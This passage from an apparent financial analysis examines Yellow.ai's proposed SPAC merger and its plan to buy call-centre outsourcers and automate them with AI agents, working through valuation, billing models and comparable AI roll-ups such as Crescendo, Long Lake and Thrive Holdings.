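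Investors keep buying new SPACs despite this. Five SPACs with a combined size of $935 million went public between 24 and 31 July 2026, and the Bluerock group priced the offering for its second SPAC that September (Bluerock Acquisition Corp. II (2026)). A SPAC offers its first buyers close to the safety of a government bond, plus a chance of a larger gain at no extra cost, so their demand shows very little about whether anybody wants to own the companies that merge with SPACs.

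### What the SEC changed in 2024

The SEC tightened its rules on SPACs in 2024, largely because of losses after the boom. A SPAC must now explain what its sponsor earns from a merger and where the sponsor's interests conflict with those of public shareholders. It must also show how the value of a share changes with the level of redemptions. Yellow.ai's investors should therefore get an official version of the redemption table above.

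Yellow.ai and its senior managers have to sign the registration statement along with the SPAC, and investors can sue them if it contains serious errors. Before 2024, target companies often left this responsibility to the SPAC.

The SEC also removed a legal protection for SPACs' forecasts. A listed company can usually make predictions about its business with little fear of lawsuits if it labels them properly and adds suitable warnings. SPACs had claimed this protection too, and some used it to publish very optimistic revenue forecasts for companies that had barely sold anything. If Yellow.ai forecasts profits from call centres it has not yet bought, it will need to show a reasonable basis for the numbers.

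These rules make a bad deal easier to spot. They don't change the founder shares or the right to redeem, so the sponsor still gains from almost any merger and public shareholders can still take their money out.

### Is nine times revenue a fair price?

Yellow.ai's pre-money valuation of $300 million is about nine times the $34 million it took in last year. Shareholders who don't redeem their shares effectively pay about 11 times, because they need the business to be worth $375 million to break even.

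Late in 2025, investors valued listed call-centre and related companies very differently relative to their revenue. Teleperformance and Concentrix, the big outsourcers, were worth well under one year's revenue. Five9 and NICE, which sell software to call centres, were worth roughly one to three times revenue, and SoundHound, a fast-growing voice-AI company, was worth more than 20 times. Among private companies, Sierra had raised money at a valuation of $10 billion, about 100 times the recurring revenue it announced two months later. These prices are a year old and some will have moved a lot, but the gaps between the groups are so large that their order is probably the same.

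Nine times revenue is a high valuation for a call-centre software company but a low one for a fast-growing AI company, so whether it is reasonable depends on which of these Yellow.ai is. The August announcement gave no growth rate, although companies with excellent growth normally state it prominently. Yellow.ai's plan to buy outsourcers makes the valuation harder to judge, because investors have been valuing such companies at less than one times revenue.

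The PIPE is better evidence for the price than the headline figure, because PIPE investors can't redeem and so are risking $30 million on Yellow.ai's future. How much better depends on their terms. Buying ordinary shares at $10 would show confidence in the valuation, but free extra shares or a promise of repayment would mean they were effectively paying less.

Yellow.ai's PIPE is also fairly small, at 10% of the company's valuation. Merlin, which makes software for flying aircraft without pilots, agreed in 2025 to merge with a SPAC, Bleichroeder, at a valuation of $800 million before new money. Investors committed more than $125 million through a PIPE, about 16% of that valuation. They paid $78 million of it at signing, according to Latham & Watkins (2025), the law firm that advised Merlin, so Merlin could spend most of the money whatever Bleichroeder's shareholders decided.

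### Why use a SPAC at all?

In an ordinary flotation, a company and its banks sell new shares at whatever price investors will pay that week. Big banks and funds are rarely interested in a company with $34 million of revenue, and if markets worsen, the company may have to cut its price or withdraw. With a SPAC, Yellow.ai could agree its valuation privately with one buyer. Other companies that market themselves as AI businesses have also chosen SPACs, including Nemi, a manufacturing company that announced a merger at a $400 million valuation in November (*Physical AI and Manufacturing Company Nemi to Go Public* (2026)).

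Yellow.ai also has a reason to list that most software companies lack, because it wants to make acquisitions and a listed company can pay for them partly in shares. The owner of a small call centre might accept $5 million in cash and $5 million in Nasdaq-listed shares, but would probably be much warier of shares in a private company that they couldn't sell.

Heavy redemptions would damage this advantage too. If investors redeemed 90% of the public shares, only about 1.7 million would remain in public hands, and the sponsor's shares would be locked up for months. With so few shares trading, even modest sales can push the price down sharply. The seller of a call-centre company who took $5 million in shares at $10 each would own about 500,000, nearly a third as many as the public held, and would struggle to sell them quickly without driving down the price.

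The share of Yellow.ai that its current owners give up also depends on redemptions. At 90% redemptions, they would give up 26% of the company for about $40 million after the underwriters' fee. If they had instead raised $40 million from private investors at the same $300 million valuation, they would have given up only 12%. They would be giving up the extra 14% in exchange for a Nasdaq listing. The merger would be much better value for them with no redemptions, when they would give up 46% for $197 million, compared with 40% in a private round of that size.

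Yellow.ai has raised almost no new money from investors since 2021, so it may not have had the private alternative. If so, even $40 million on these terms could be worth having. But that would buy far fewer call centres than the $200 million publicised in August, and Yellow.ai would need to borrow, or persuade sellers to take its shares, to build a sizeable group.

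## How could buying a call-centre company and automating it make money?

Yellow.ai would make money if it cut a call centre's costs by more than clients' payments fell. The saving on wages could be large. But a client that pays by the hour wouldn't pay for the hours the software saves, so the contracts matter at least as much as the technology.

### Why own the call centre?

The argument is that companies spend far more on service staff than on software. IBISWorld, a market-research firm, puts the benchmark price of outsourced work at $2,700 per employee per month in 2026, or $32,400 a year. Customer-service software usually costs $50 to $200 per user per month. If Yellow.ai's AI agents can do the work of 50 people, the company could earn far more by selling the finished work than by selling the software.

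An owner may also be able to automate a call centre faster than a software supplier can. The supplier has to persuade the outsourcer to buy, and an outsourcer that bills by the hour loses revenue if the software works, so its managers have good reason not to go beyond a small trial. A new owner can tell them to send calls to the AI agent and stop replacing staff who leave. But the owner still needs a client's permission to connect the agent to the client's systems, such as a retailer's order system, and the client may be reluctant to give it.

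Buying an outsourcer with 30 clients would give Yellow.ai 30 working relationships at once, when winning each one separately might take months. The outsourcer would also have years of recorded calls, which show how experienced staff deal with cases the manual doesn't cover. Yellow.ai could test a new agent on past complaints before it deals with customers. But the recordings usually belong to the client, and the outsourcer holds them only to provide the service. Yellow.ai would probably need permission to use one retailer's calls to train an agent for another, which could delay the industry-specific models it wants to build.

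Finally, Yellow.ai could gain because investors value software companies at a higher multiple of earnings than outsourcers. Late in 2025 they valued the biggest listed outsourcers at roughly four or five times EBITDA, while established software companies often sold for 10 to 20 times. If Yellow.ai bought a dollar of yearly profit for $7 and investors then valued it at $15 because it belonged to a software company, Yellow.ai's shareholders would gain $8 without any change in the call centre. Many roll-ups depend on this effect. It works only while investors see the group as a software company, and they may stop once most of its revenue comes from call centres.

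The Next Web points out that the owner takes on staff turnover and the risk of losing clients as well as the payroll. A software supplier has much less of its own money at stake if a call centre loses its biggest contract.

### How outsourcers charge

Suppose the retailer pays its outsourcer $15 an hour for each worker, and each worker answers six calls an hour, so a call costs the retailer $2.50. An AI agent then starts handling half of the calls, at a running cost of 50 cents each.

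If the retailer pays by the hour, its bill for every 100 calls falls from $250 to $125 because it needs half as many hours. The outsourcer saves the wages for 50 calls but loses all the revenue from them, and it must also pay $25 for the AI agent. Unless it can charge separately for the AI agent, it is worse off.

If the retailer pays per call, the outsourcer still collects $250 and keeps the saving. It also gets paid twice when the agent orders the wrong kettle and the customer has to call again, so clients who pay per call usually want targets for quality and repeat calls.

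Under a third method, the client pays per resolved case. The outsourcer again keeps the saving, but it earns nothing from a call that fails to solve the problem. This suits a company that trusts its software, but it can lead to arguments over what counts as resolved.

Call-centre companies still very commonly charge per hour or per employee, and IBISWorld uses the employee as its unit for the whole trade. Yellow.ai would therefore have to renegotiate many of the contracts it bought, preferably before it automated the work. It could offer the retailer a lower total bill in return for a price per case. The retailer's purchasing department would then know to expect large savings and would ask for a good part of them.

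Even a fixed price per call protects the saving only while the contract lasts. Contracts often last one to three years, and many let the client leave on a few months' notice. At renewal the retailer can ask for bids from other outsourcers that use similar AI.

### An outsourcer with $100 million of revenue

An imaginary outsourcer has revenue of $100 million a year. It spends $70 million on the people who do the clients' work and $20 million on everything else, such as managers, offices and recruitment. That leaves EBITDA of $10 million. Yellow.ai buys the company for $70 million, or seven times EBITDA. AI agents then remove 40% of the labour, which saves $28 million a year. The agents cost $6 million a year to run.

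| $ millions a year | Revenue | Agent labour | Other costs | AI | EBITDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 70 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Revenue holds | 100 | 42 | 20 | 6 | 32 |
| Clients win back half the labour saving | 86 | 42 | 20 | 6 | 18 |
| All billing is hourly, and revenue falls 40% | 60 | 42 | 20 | 6 | −8 |

The software works equally well in the last three rows. The $40 million difference between the best result and the worst comes entirely from what clients pay.

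Most outsourcers bill in more than one way. If automation cuts revenue from hourly contracts by 40% and other revenue stays the same, every 10% of the business billed hourly reduces EBITDA by $4 million. With 55% of revenue on hourly contracts, EBITDA is $10 million, the same as before automation. Above that share, automation would lower EBITDA, so Yellow.ai would do better to change the contracts before automating.

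Price cuts could pass 79% of the labour saving to clients, lowering their bills by 22%, before EBITDA fell below the original $10 million. But the owner needs EBITDA above $10 million to recover the cost of switching to automation.

### Are these figures realistic?

Concentrix spent about 64% of its revenue in fiscal 2024 on the direct cost of serving clients, mostly wages. Its EBITDA, adjusted for one-off items, was about 16% of revenue. The imaginary company is therefore more labour-intensive and less profitable than Concentrix. TTEC, a listed American rival about a quarter of Concentrix's size, had an adjusted EBITDA margin of about 10%. Yellow.ai is more likely to be able to afford a much smaller version of TTEC.

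With Concentrix's proportions, EBITDA in the three cases would be about $36 million, $23 million and -$4 million. The pattern is the same, so the example doesn't depend on an unusually weak outsourcer. However, a buyer would have to pay more for the better margin, about $112 million at seven times EBITDA.

The $6 million for AI looks low. At IBISWorld's price, $100 million pays for about 3,100 employees, and 40% of them is about 1,230 people. If each deals with 50 customers a day on 230 days a year, the AI agents have to take over about 14 million contacts a year, and $6 million works out at about 42 cents per contact. That may be enough for chat, but a six-minute phone call could easily cost more, including speech recognition, the language model and the phone line. At the 99 cents that Intercom has charged per solved problem, the bill would be $14 million and every result in the table would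 be $8 million worse.

Intercom's price also gives an idea of what Yellow.ai could earn by simply selling its software to the same outsourcer. It would collect $14 million a year, spend $6 million running the agents and make $8 million, without paying $70 million for the company. As the owner, it would add $22 million to EBITDA if revenue held, but only $8 million if clients won back half the labour saving. Owning the call centre therefore beats supplying it only if the owner keeps more than about half of what it saves on wages. (This assumes the outsourcer would buy the software. If hourly billing makes it refuse, a purchase may be the only way in.)

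The 40% is the boldest assumption. It depends on how many contacts AI agents can actually resolve, which a later section examines, and on the owner turning automated calls into fewer paid hours. A call centre that automates 40% of its calls may not be able to cut 40% of its staff, because the remaining calls tend to be longer and someone has to be there when they come in.

### The cost of getting there

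Laying off 40% of the workforce with three months' pay would cost $7 million. Connecting the agents to clients' systems, testing them, and running people and software side by side for a while might cost another $8 million. That $8 million is a guess, and an outsourcer with 30 clients on 30 different order systems could easily spend more. These one-off costs bring the total outlay to $85 million.

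The owner might avoid much of the severance by not replacing people who leave. Call centres commonly lose 30% to 40% of their staff every year, so the owner could reach the lower headcount in a little over a year. But the people who leave may not be those whose work the software can do, and the savings would come later than with layoffs.

If labour costs fall steadily over the first year and revenue holds, the company saves $14 million that year. After $6 million for AI and $15 million of one-off costs, it makes $3 million, less than a third of what it made before Yellow.ai bought it. Listed companies often leave severance and integration costs out of "adjusted" EBITDA, so the company could report adjusted EBITDA of $18 million for that year.

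After that, the purchase can pay for itself fairly quickly. Yellow.ai would recover $85 million in under three years at $32 million a year, or in a little under five at $18 million. Without automation, recovering the original $70 million would take seven years. All these periods leave out tax, interest and new equipment, and the first two also leave out the slow first year.

Yellow.ai could also profit by reselling the company. At seven times EBITDA, it would be worth $224 million if revenue held and $126 million if clients won back half the saving, both more than the $85 million spent. The plan can therefore work without investors valuing a call centre like a software company, but Yellow.ai needs to keep a good share of the savings long enough for a buyer to believe in them.

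### How many call centres could Yellow.ai buy?

At a price of $85 million for each $100 million of revenue, Yellow.ai could use $200 million to buy outsourcers with about $235 million of revenue and 7,300 employees. This assumes that no Bluerock shareholders redeem their shares and that Yellow.ai spends nothing on its software or sales. If holders redeem 90% of the public shares, $47 million would be left before fees, enough to buy outsourcers with about $55 million of revenue and 1,700 employees. Fees would probably reduce that to $35 million or less, enough to buy at most about $41 million of revenue.

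Even that last purchase would bring in more revenue than Yellow.ai has now, so more than half the group's sales would then come from outsourcing. Investors would have an obvious reason to value the group more like Concentrix than like Sierra.

Borrowing would let Yellow.ai buy more with its own money. If a lender financed half the purchase price, Yellow.ai would need only $50 million of its own for the imaginary outsourcer, and $200 million would buy about $400 million of revenue. At 10% interest, the loan would cost $3.5 million a year, which the owner could easily pay with EBITDA of $18 million. In the hourly-billing case, the owner would owe the same interest while losing $8 million a year. Lenders may therefore not want to lend much against contracts the borrower plans to rewrite.

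A small budget also makes luck more important. A group with ten outsourcers can survive one bad purchase. Yellow.ai might be able to afford only one or two sizeable ones, so the loss of a single client could determine whether the plan makes money.

### Does the market forecast hold up?

Yellow.ai's claim that outsourcing will grow from $384 billion to $906 billion by 2035 is similar to other forecasts, but its figure for AI agents looks much too high. *Yellow.ai, a Global Leader in Enterprise Agentic AI, to Go Public* gives no source for either.

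Estimates of today's market vary a good deal. Stealth Agents' *BPO Industry Revenue Growth*, a page by an outsourcing company, collects five research firms' figures for 2026, from $350 billion to $436 billion. Yellow.ai's number falls within that range. The long-range forecasts are also fairly close to its own:

| Forecast for all outsourcing | Starting size | Later size | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
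| Yellow.ai | $384 billion (2026) | $906 billion (2035) | 10.0% |
| SNS Insider | $340 billion (2025) | $889 billion (2035) | 10.1% |
| Grand View Research | $359 billion (2026) | $696 billion (2033) | 9.9% |
| MarketPublishers | $269 billion (2025) | $594 billion (2034) | 9.2% |

The closest match is SNS Insider's *Business Process Outsourcing (BPO) Market*, but it isn't close enough to be the obvious source. Grand View Research's *Global BPO Market to Reach $695.8 Billion by 2033* (2026) implies about $840 billion in 2035 if its growth rate continues. Agreement between such firms is weak evidence because they often extend recent growth in similar ways. Market Research Future gives two totals for 2035 on the same page, $783.6 billion and $821.5 billion.

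Most of this money goes to services other than call centres. MarketPublishers' *Business Process Outsourcing market Outlook 2026-2034* includes purchasing, insurance claims, identity checks and the moderation of online content. In SNS Insider's breakdown for 2025, IT and software services make up 28%, customer support 24%, finance and accounting 18%, and research and analysis 8%. At 24%, customer support would be about $92 billion of Yellow.ai's $384 billion. Stealth Agents puts customer service at about $150 billion, presumably with a broader definition. Either market is more than large enough for a company with $200 million to spend. The August announcement doesn't give a figure for customer support, which is Yellow.ai's main business.

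The AI part of the forecast has a more serious problem, because it exceeds two other forecasts for the whole AI agent market. Yellow.ai puts AI agents within outsourcing at $295 billion in 2035. Global Market Insights' *AI Agents Market Size & Share 2026-2035* (2026) puts AI agents for every purpose, including related services, at only $126 billion that year, and Roots Analysis' *AI Agents Market* puts them at $221 billion. Either these firms are far too cautious or Yellow.ai is using a very different definition.

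Yellow.ai's numbers resemble a forecast for agentic AI as a whole. Precedence Research's *Agentic AI Market Size to Reach USD 199.05 Billion by 2034* (2025) forecasts that this market will grow by 43.84% a year from $7.55 billion in 2025. This implies $10.9 billion in 2026 and, if the same growth continues for another year after 2034, about $286 billion in 2035. Yellow.ai's figures are $12 billion in 2026, $295 billion in 2035 and growth of about 43% a year. The match isn't exact and may be a coincidence, but it suggests that Yellow.ai, or its source, may have counted a forecast for AI agents in all industries as part of the outsourcing market. If so, subtracting $295 billion from $906 billion to get $611 billion of other outsourcing would make no sense.

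In a higher forecast, Gartner (2025) projected that agentic AI could, in the best case, bring in more than $450 billion of business-software revenue by 2035. Outsourcing would have to take about two-thirds of that to reach $295 billion. Deloitte, the consultancy, averages several estimates for autonomous agents and gets $35 billion in 2030, while Yellow.ai's growth rate implies about $50 billion that year in outsourcing alone.

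The forecast also has to account for the low cost of AI. In the retailer's example, an automated call costs a fifth as much as one answered by a person. If clients paid that lower price, $295 billion would buy work that costs almost $1.5 trillion today, nearly four times the size of the outsourcing market. For AI agents to earn $295 billion, clients would have to buy far more service than they do now or keep paying close to the price of human labour. Continued high prices would benefit the owner of an automated call centre, but competition makes them seem unlikely.

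New business-process contracts signed in 2025 were worth $7.3 billion a year, down 14%, according to figures from the research firm ISG cited by Stealth Agents. Total revenue can still rise because older contracts continue, and one bad year doesn't disprove a ten-year forecast. Outsourcers with few new contracts may be more willing to sell to Yellow.ai, but their lack of new business should worry it once it owns them.

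The claim that people answer 85% of customer-service calls also comes without a source. It is plausible, since Gartner predicted in 2022 that AI would automate about one in ten agent interactions by 2026, which would leave roughly 90% to people. But the figure depends on what counts as a call. If a caller hangs up after a recorded menu gives the shop's opening hours, some surveys would count a call answered by a machine and others would count no call at all. The figure also covers only who answers calls today, so an investor can't use it to work out how many of those calls software could handle, or what a client would pay for them afterwards.

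### Why clients might not go along

Prices may fall faster than Yellow.ai can cut costs. IBISWorld describes outsourcing suppliers as highly fragmented, meaning that many firms compete and none dominates. That gives a roll-up plenty of small companies to buy, but it also makes it easier for clients to switch suppliers when a contract ends. Once several bidders have good AI agents, clients should be able to get most of the savings through lower prices.

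Yellow.ai could reply that clients are slow to act, and that two years at the old price could repay a large part of the purchase. This is a stronger argument than pointing to rising prices. IBISWorld's benchmark has risen by 4.29% a year since 2023, while AI chatbots were spreading rapidly, but it measures the price per employee. A retailer that needs 60 outsourced staff instead of 100 pays much less in total even if each of them costs 10% more.

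Clients could also automate the work themselves. Gartner predicted that 40% of business applications would include task-specific AI agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025. Many retailers will therefore have an agent in software they already pay for. Large companies, which make up 63% of outsourcing clients by SNS Insider's count, can usually afford a team to set up the agent.

Some clients won't want to run AI agents themselves. They hired an outsourcer because they didn't want to run customer service, and AI agents need people to correct them, update them and take over difficult calls. A company that offers both the software and the people has a decent case to make to these clients, particularly medium-sized ones.

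But a client can automate the easy calls and leave the outsourcer with the hard ones. If the remaining calls take 15 minutes instead of 10, a person handles four an hour and brings in $10 at the old price of $2.50 each. That person costs $10.50 an hour at the imaginary outsourcer, where labour took 70% of revenue before the calls got longer. The outsourcer would then lose money on every call under the contract that was supposed to protect the savings, even before paying for the building.

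Yellow.ai's existing customers may object as well. One of them, VIPdesk, is an outsourcer whose chief AI officer says in *Yellow.ai, Global Leader in Enterprise Agentic AI, to Go Public* that "our clients are thrilled" with the results. A call centre owned by Yellow.ai could try to win those clients. VIPdesk might reasonably worry about a competitor that stores its conversations, knows how many it handles and sets the price it pays for software.

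Yellow.ai could keep the two businesses apart, with separate staff and contracts that forbid the services arm to see customers' data. Its separate finance chief for the platform would help. Companies sometimes buy from competitors. Netflix runs on Amazon's cloud computing service although Amazon has its own video service, but many retailers avoid the cloud service because Amazon competes with them. Most of Yellow.ai's 650 clients are probably not outsourcers, so it could withstand losing a few that are. The larger loss would be future sales to outsourcers, which might prefer a supplier that promises never to compete with them.

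Finally, some contracts let the client leave if the outsourcer gets a new owner. Suppose a client that provides 30% of the imaginary outsourcer's revenue leaves this way. Revenue falls to $70 million and agent labour to $49 million, but the other $20 million of costs remains, at least for a while. EBITDA drops from $10 million to $1 million before Yellow.ai has automated anything.

A buyer can protect itself by asking the largest clients for their consent before it completes the purchase, or by paying part of the price a year later and only if those clients stay. Sellers accept such terms quite often, though they are harder to get if other bidders offer all the cash upfront. They also don't protect the buyer from a client that consents to the sale, waits for its contract to expire, and then asks for a lower price that reflects the savings from automation.

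## How have similar attempts fared?

Over the past few years, venture capital firms have put billions of dollars into companies that buy service firms and rebuild them with AI. PYMNTS's *Buy the Firm, Then Rebuild It With AI* (2026) lists accounting firms, rental agencies and call centres among the targets. These "AI roll-ups" have found plenty of investors and firms to buy. It is much less clear whether automation has made the firms more profitable, because nearly all the reports of gains come from the buyers or their backers.

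### Crescendo and PartnerHero

The closest precedent for Yellow.ai's plan is Crescendo's purchase of PartnerHero in October 2024. Crescendo, a San Francisco company founded the year before, had AI software for customer service and 20 employees. PartnerHero was an outsourcer with 3,000 staff and more than 200 clients, including Khan Academy and Udemy.

Crescendo (2024) did not disclose the price, but it announced on the same day that it had raised $50 million over the previous year. General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm, led the investment at a valuation of $500 million, according to Sacra's *Crescendo*, a company profile. Alorica, a large outsourcer, also invested. According to Sacra, Crescendo had never raised any other money, so it can't have paid more than $50 million in cash unless it borrowed. The sellers may well have taken part of the price in shares. This is encouraging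 for Yellow.ai, which may get less than $50 million from its merger and would also want to pay partly in shares.

Crescendo says it charges only for outcomes, such as a solved problem, not hours worked. In October 2025 it added a "Total Outcome Guarantee". For clients who accept the new terms, it has therefore removed the hourly billing that could ruin Yellow.ai's plan. There is no public figure for how many of PartnerHero's old clients have accepted them.

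General Catalyst's *The Future of Services* (2025) reports that Crescendo is installing its software at PartnerHero's 200 clients, "taking gross margins to 60-65% or more". That would be well above Concentrix's gross margin of about 36%, and above the 52% that the imaginary outsourcer in the previous section would reach if it automated 40% of its labour and kept all its revenue.

But the wording doesn't make clear whether Crescendo had reached this margin across all 200 clients, at the first few, or not yet. General Catalyst also owns part of Crescendo and was promoting the strategy to founders and investors. Capital and Clarity's newsletter *The General Catalyst Behind $1.5 Billion of AI Roll-Ups* repeats a claim that Crescendo's margins are four times those of traditional operators. If this means gross margin, traditional operators would earn only about 16%, less than half Concentrix's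 margin.

General Catalyst also reports that Crescendo tripled the number of resolved calls at a regional telecom company in the first week. Customers had stopped reporting faults because they kept getting busy signals. An outsourcer that charges per solved problem would earn more from such a rise, but the telecom company might object to the higher bill. One week is too short to show whether the rise would last or came from a backlog of old faults.

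In April 2026 Crescendo (2026) announced more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue, reached in under two years. Much of that may have come with PartnerHero. At IBISWorld's benchmark price of $32,400 per employee, 3,000 outsourced staff would bring in about $97 million a year without any AI. (PartnerHero may have earned less, since it employed people in many countries, some of them cheaper than the benchmark.)

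Crescendo's headcount would help show how much of the work its software does. If the company still has 3,000 employees, its revenue is about $33,000 per employee, much like an ordinary outsourcer's. With 1,500, the figure would be twice that, and the software would clearly be doing a lot of the work. Crescendo gave no headcount, margin or profit in its April announcement.

### General Catalyst's wider programme

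Crescendo is part of a much larger investment programme at General Catalyst. When the firm raised about $8 billion in October 2024, it set aside $1.5 billion for what it calls its "creation" strategy, its chief executive, Hemant Taneja, told Fortune (2024). General Catalyst helps start companies that develop AI for one kind of service, then gives them money to buy firms in that trade. Newcomer's *Inside the VC Roll-up Craze That Has Taken Silicon Valley by Storm* counts at least ten such companies.

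General Catalyst wants these companies to double the profit margins of the firms they buy, often to between 30% and 40%, and to grow by 10% to 20% a year. It calls its goal a "Rule of 60" because it wants a company's growth rate and profit margin to add up to 60, while software investors look for at least 40. A company would reach 60 only at the top of both ranges.

Three of its companies show how much the evidence varies:

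- Titan buys firms that run other companies' computer systems. It raised $74 million and bought RFA, which has more than 400 clients in finance, according to Private Equity Wire's *General Catalyst backs AI-driven IT services platform Titan with $74m investment*. General Catalyst says Titan cut the time to set up a new user from weeks to minutes, but gives no profit figure.
- Eudia sells legal work to companies. In July 2025 it bought Johnson Hana, which brought it a team of more than 300 people. General Catalyst reported on it a month later, too early for results.
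- Dwelly had bought six British letting agencies by August 2025. General Catalyst says EBITDA margins doubled at the agencies where Dwelly had fully installed its technology.

Dwelly's result is the only one of the three that concerns profit. It would be more informative with the starting profit margin, because going from 3% to 6% is much easier than going from 15% to 30%. Some of the gain could also have come from ordinary roll-up savings, such as closing a second office in the same town.

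### Long Lake

Long Lake, also backed by General Catalyst, began with companies that manage homeowners' associations, which look after shared property in many American housing developments. By August 2025 it had bought 18 businesses in several trades. It had raised $670 million and reached $100 million of EBITDA in under two years, according to Capital and Clarity.

Nearly all of Long Lake's EBITDA could have come from profits its businesses were already earning when it bought them, rather than from AI. At seven times EBITDA, $670 million would buy businesses that already earn $96 million a year. This is only a rough check, because Long Lake may have paid a different multiple, borrowed, or kept some of its cash. Since buying another profitable business raises total profit, an investor would need to compare the profits of the same 18 businesses before and after automation to judge its effect.

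General Catalyst reports productivity gains of 25% to 30% for staff who manage homeowners' associations. If they do 25% to 30% more work per hour, the same work takes 20% to 23% fewer hours. The imaginary outsourcer needed 40% fewer hours, which would require a productivity gain of about 67%.

Long Lake then made a much larger purchase, agreeing in May 2026 to buy American Express Global Business Travel (Amex GBT), which books and manages companies' business trips, for about $6.3 billion. It has since completed the deal, according to TourMaG's *Amex GBT rachetée par Long Lake, spécialisée dans l'IA*. CAPA's *Long Lake to acquire American Express Global Business Travel* (2026) puts Amex GBT's 2025 revenue at $2.7 billion and its net profit at $111 million. Amex GBT's agents rebook travellers when flights are cancelled, so some of their work is similar to a call centre's.

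Long Lake paid $9.50 a share for Amex GBT, 60% above the previous closing price (Bloomberg, *General Catalyst's Long Lake to Buy Amex GBT for $6.3 Billion*, 2026). American Express (2026) expected about $1.5 billion for its stake of roughly 30%, which implies about $5 billion for all the shares. The premium was therefore about $1.9 billion, or 17 years of Amex GBT's profit at the 2025 rate. If the stock market had valued Amex GBT correctly, Long Lake must add that much value to break even.

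Long Lake's $6.3bn acquisition of Amex GBT was funded partly by investors and partly by bank loans, according to Financier Worldwide's *Long Lake agrees $6.3bn take-private acquisition of Amex GBT* (2026). S&P Global's *Long Lake's €5.39B takeover of Amex GBT tops European M&A activity* (2026) reports that the credit-rating agencies Fitch and S&P both warned they might downgrade Amex GBT, mainly because it could end up with more debt under its new owner. These warnings are among the few outside assessments of any AI roll-up, though they concern the financing and not the software.

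Amex GBT's history should also interest Bluerock's shareholders, because it went public through a SPAC merger in 2022, at $10 a share. Just before Long Lake's offer, the shares traded at about $5.93, so investors who had held them since the merger had lost about 40%. Even the generous offer left them 5% short of the $10 they could have had by redeeming.

### Thrive Holdings

Thrive Holdings is the best-funded of these ventures. Joshua Kushner created it in 2025 as an offshoot of his venture capital firm, Thrive Capital, to buy accounting and IT-support firms and put engineers inside them. In August 2026 it raised more than $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, with the Japanese group SoftBank among the lead investors. It has raised over $3 billion in total and owns more than 70 businesses, according to *Thrive Holdings raises $2bn at a $12bn valuation* (Dina, 2026).

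Pulse 2.0's *Shield Lands $100 Million From Thrive Holdings* reported that Shield, Thrive's IT arm, had nine companies, more than 1,500 customers and over $100 million in yearly revenue. By August it had around 20 companies. SiliconANGLE's *Shield raises $100M to acquire more managed service providers* (2026) reports that Shield buys between 60% and 90% of each firm. The former owners may therefore keep a stake, which would give them a reason to look after clients and make the software work. Yellow.ai could do the same, and would then also need less cash for each purchase.

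Thrive says Shield's tools have made its help desks 36 times faster at resolving problems. It also says the tax software at Current, its accounting arm, has processed more than 7,000 returns with 98% accuracy and cut preparation time by over 30%. Dina points out that nobody has audited these figures and that Thrive has published no baselines for them.

The software has also handled only 7,000 tax returns, about three and a half for each of Current's more than 2,000 professionals. Even if many of them don't do tax work, that is a small fraction of the firms' annual work, so a 30% time saving on it would hardly affect profits yet.

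OpenAI took a stake in Thrive Holdings in December 2025 and agreed to put its own research and engineering teams inside the firm's businesses. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Takes Stake in Thrive Holdings, Adding to Circular Deals* (2025) reports that Thrive Capital is one of OpenAI's top investors. Each has an interest in the other's success, so OpenAI's support isn't an independent endorsement, but it is a real practical advantage that a call-centre owner with $40 million can't expect to have.

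### What the large outsourcers are doing

Capgemini, a French consulting and IT company, took a more conventional route in October 2025, when it completed its $3.3 billion cash purchase of WNS, an outsourcer with about 65,000 employees. WNS handles customer service and a lot of back-office work, such as processing insurance claims and keeping accounts. Capgemini presented the purchase as a way to sell business processes rebuilt around AI agents.

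Capgemini paid about 2.6 times WNS's yearly revenue of $1.27 billion. WNS already had an operating margin of about 19%, which helps explain the high price. When it announced the deal, Capgemini expected to save €50 million to €70 million a year by the end of 2027, or roughly 5% to 6% of WNS's revenue. It also expected €100 million to €140 million of extra sales. Those gains are modest compared with General Catalyst's hopes of doubling margins. Judging by these forecasts, Capgemini, which knows this trade well, saw more money in selling AI services to its existing clients than in cutting WNS's staff.

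Teleperformance and Concentrix, the big call-centre companies, are adding AI to businesses they already own. Revenue at both grew by around 2% or less in 2025, and in January 2026 Concentrix forecast growth of 1.5% to 3% for the new fiscal year, before currency effects. Clients were still buying a lot of human service, though the number of calls staff answered could still have fallen if prices rose along with wages.

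AI hadn't raised margins at Teleperformance or Concentrix either. Teleperformance's operating margin, before some acquisition costs and one-off items, stayed close to 15% in 2025. Concentrix's adjusted operating margin fell from nearly 14% to about 13%. Benaich and Mrkšić (2025) report in *'AI roll-up' investors think services firms can trade more like software companies* that Concentrix had installed generative AI products at more than 1,000 customers by mid-2025. If installing good software were enough to raise an outsourcer's profits, some sign of it should have appeared at Concentrix. AI may have saved money, with most of the savings going to clients.

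Investors expect worse, and by the end of 2025 shares in both companies had fallen roughly 80% or more from their peaks around the start of 2022. AI is one cause, along with higher interest rates, the end of the pandemic boom in online shopping, and debt from two large acquisitions. Low share prices should make outsourcers cheaper for Yellow.ai to buy, but they also mean it can't count on reselling one at a good price.

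### Why roll-ups fail

Roll-ups had a poor record long before AI. Paul Carroll and Chunka Mui, who studied hundreds of business failures, wrote in *Harvard Business Review* in 2008 that more than two-thirds of roll-ups had created no value for investors. The usual causes are too much debt, trouble combining the companies, and overpaying. These tend to make each other worse, since a buyer that has overpaid with borrowed money has little time to fix the business.

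Canada's Loewen Group borrowed heavily in the 1990s to buy funeral homes across North America. It went bankrupt in 1999, even though few businesses have steadier demand. Call centres can lose contracts much more easily than funeral homes can lose a town's business, so a call-centre roll-up can probably carry less debt than Loewen did. This matters because Yellow.ai may need to borrow if redemptions are high.

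Concentrix's experience shows the risk of overpaying for call-centre companies. In 2023 it bought Webhelp, a French rival, in a deal worth about $4.8 billion. For fiscal 2025 it wrote down the value of its past acquisitions by about $1.5 billion. Concentrix had decades of experience in running call centres, while Yellow.ai has hired people with that experience but has never run one itself.

Integration may be the hardest part of an AI roll-up, because the buyer has to change how everyone works as well as merge accounts and offices. Tower Research's *The AI Services Opportunity Starts at Zero* argues that introducing AI is "patchy and slow" in established firms, and that it's better to build a new service company. A new company has no staff to retrain and no hourly contracts to rewrite. But it also has no clients, and they are the main thing Yellow.ai would be paying for.

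A roll-up's problems can also go unnoticed for years, often until it stops buying companies, because every purchase adds revenue and profit. Yellow.ai could make such problems easier to spot by reporting the results of each call centre it has owned for more than a year.

### The case for and against AI roll-ups

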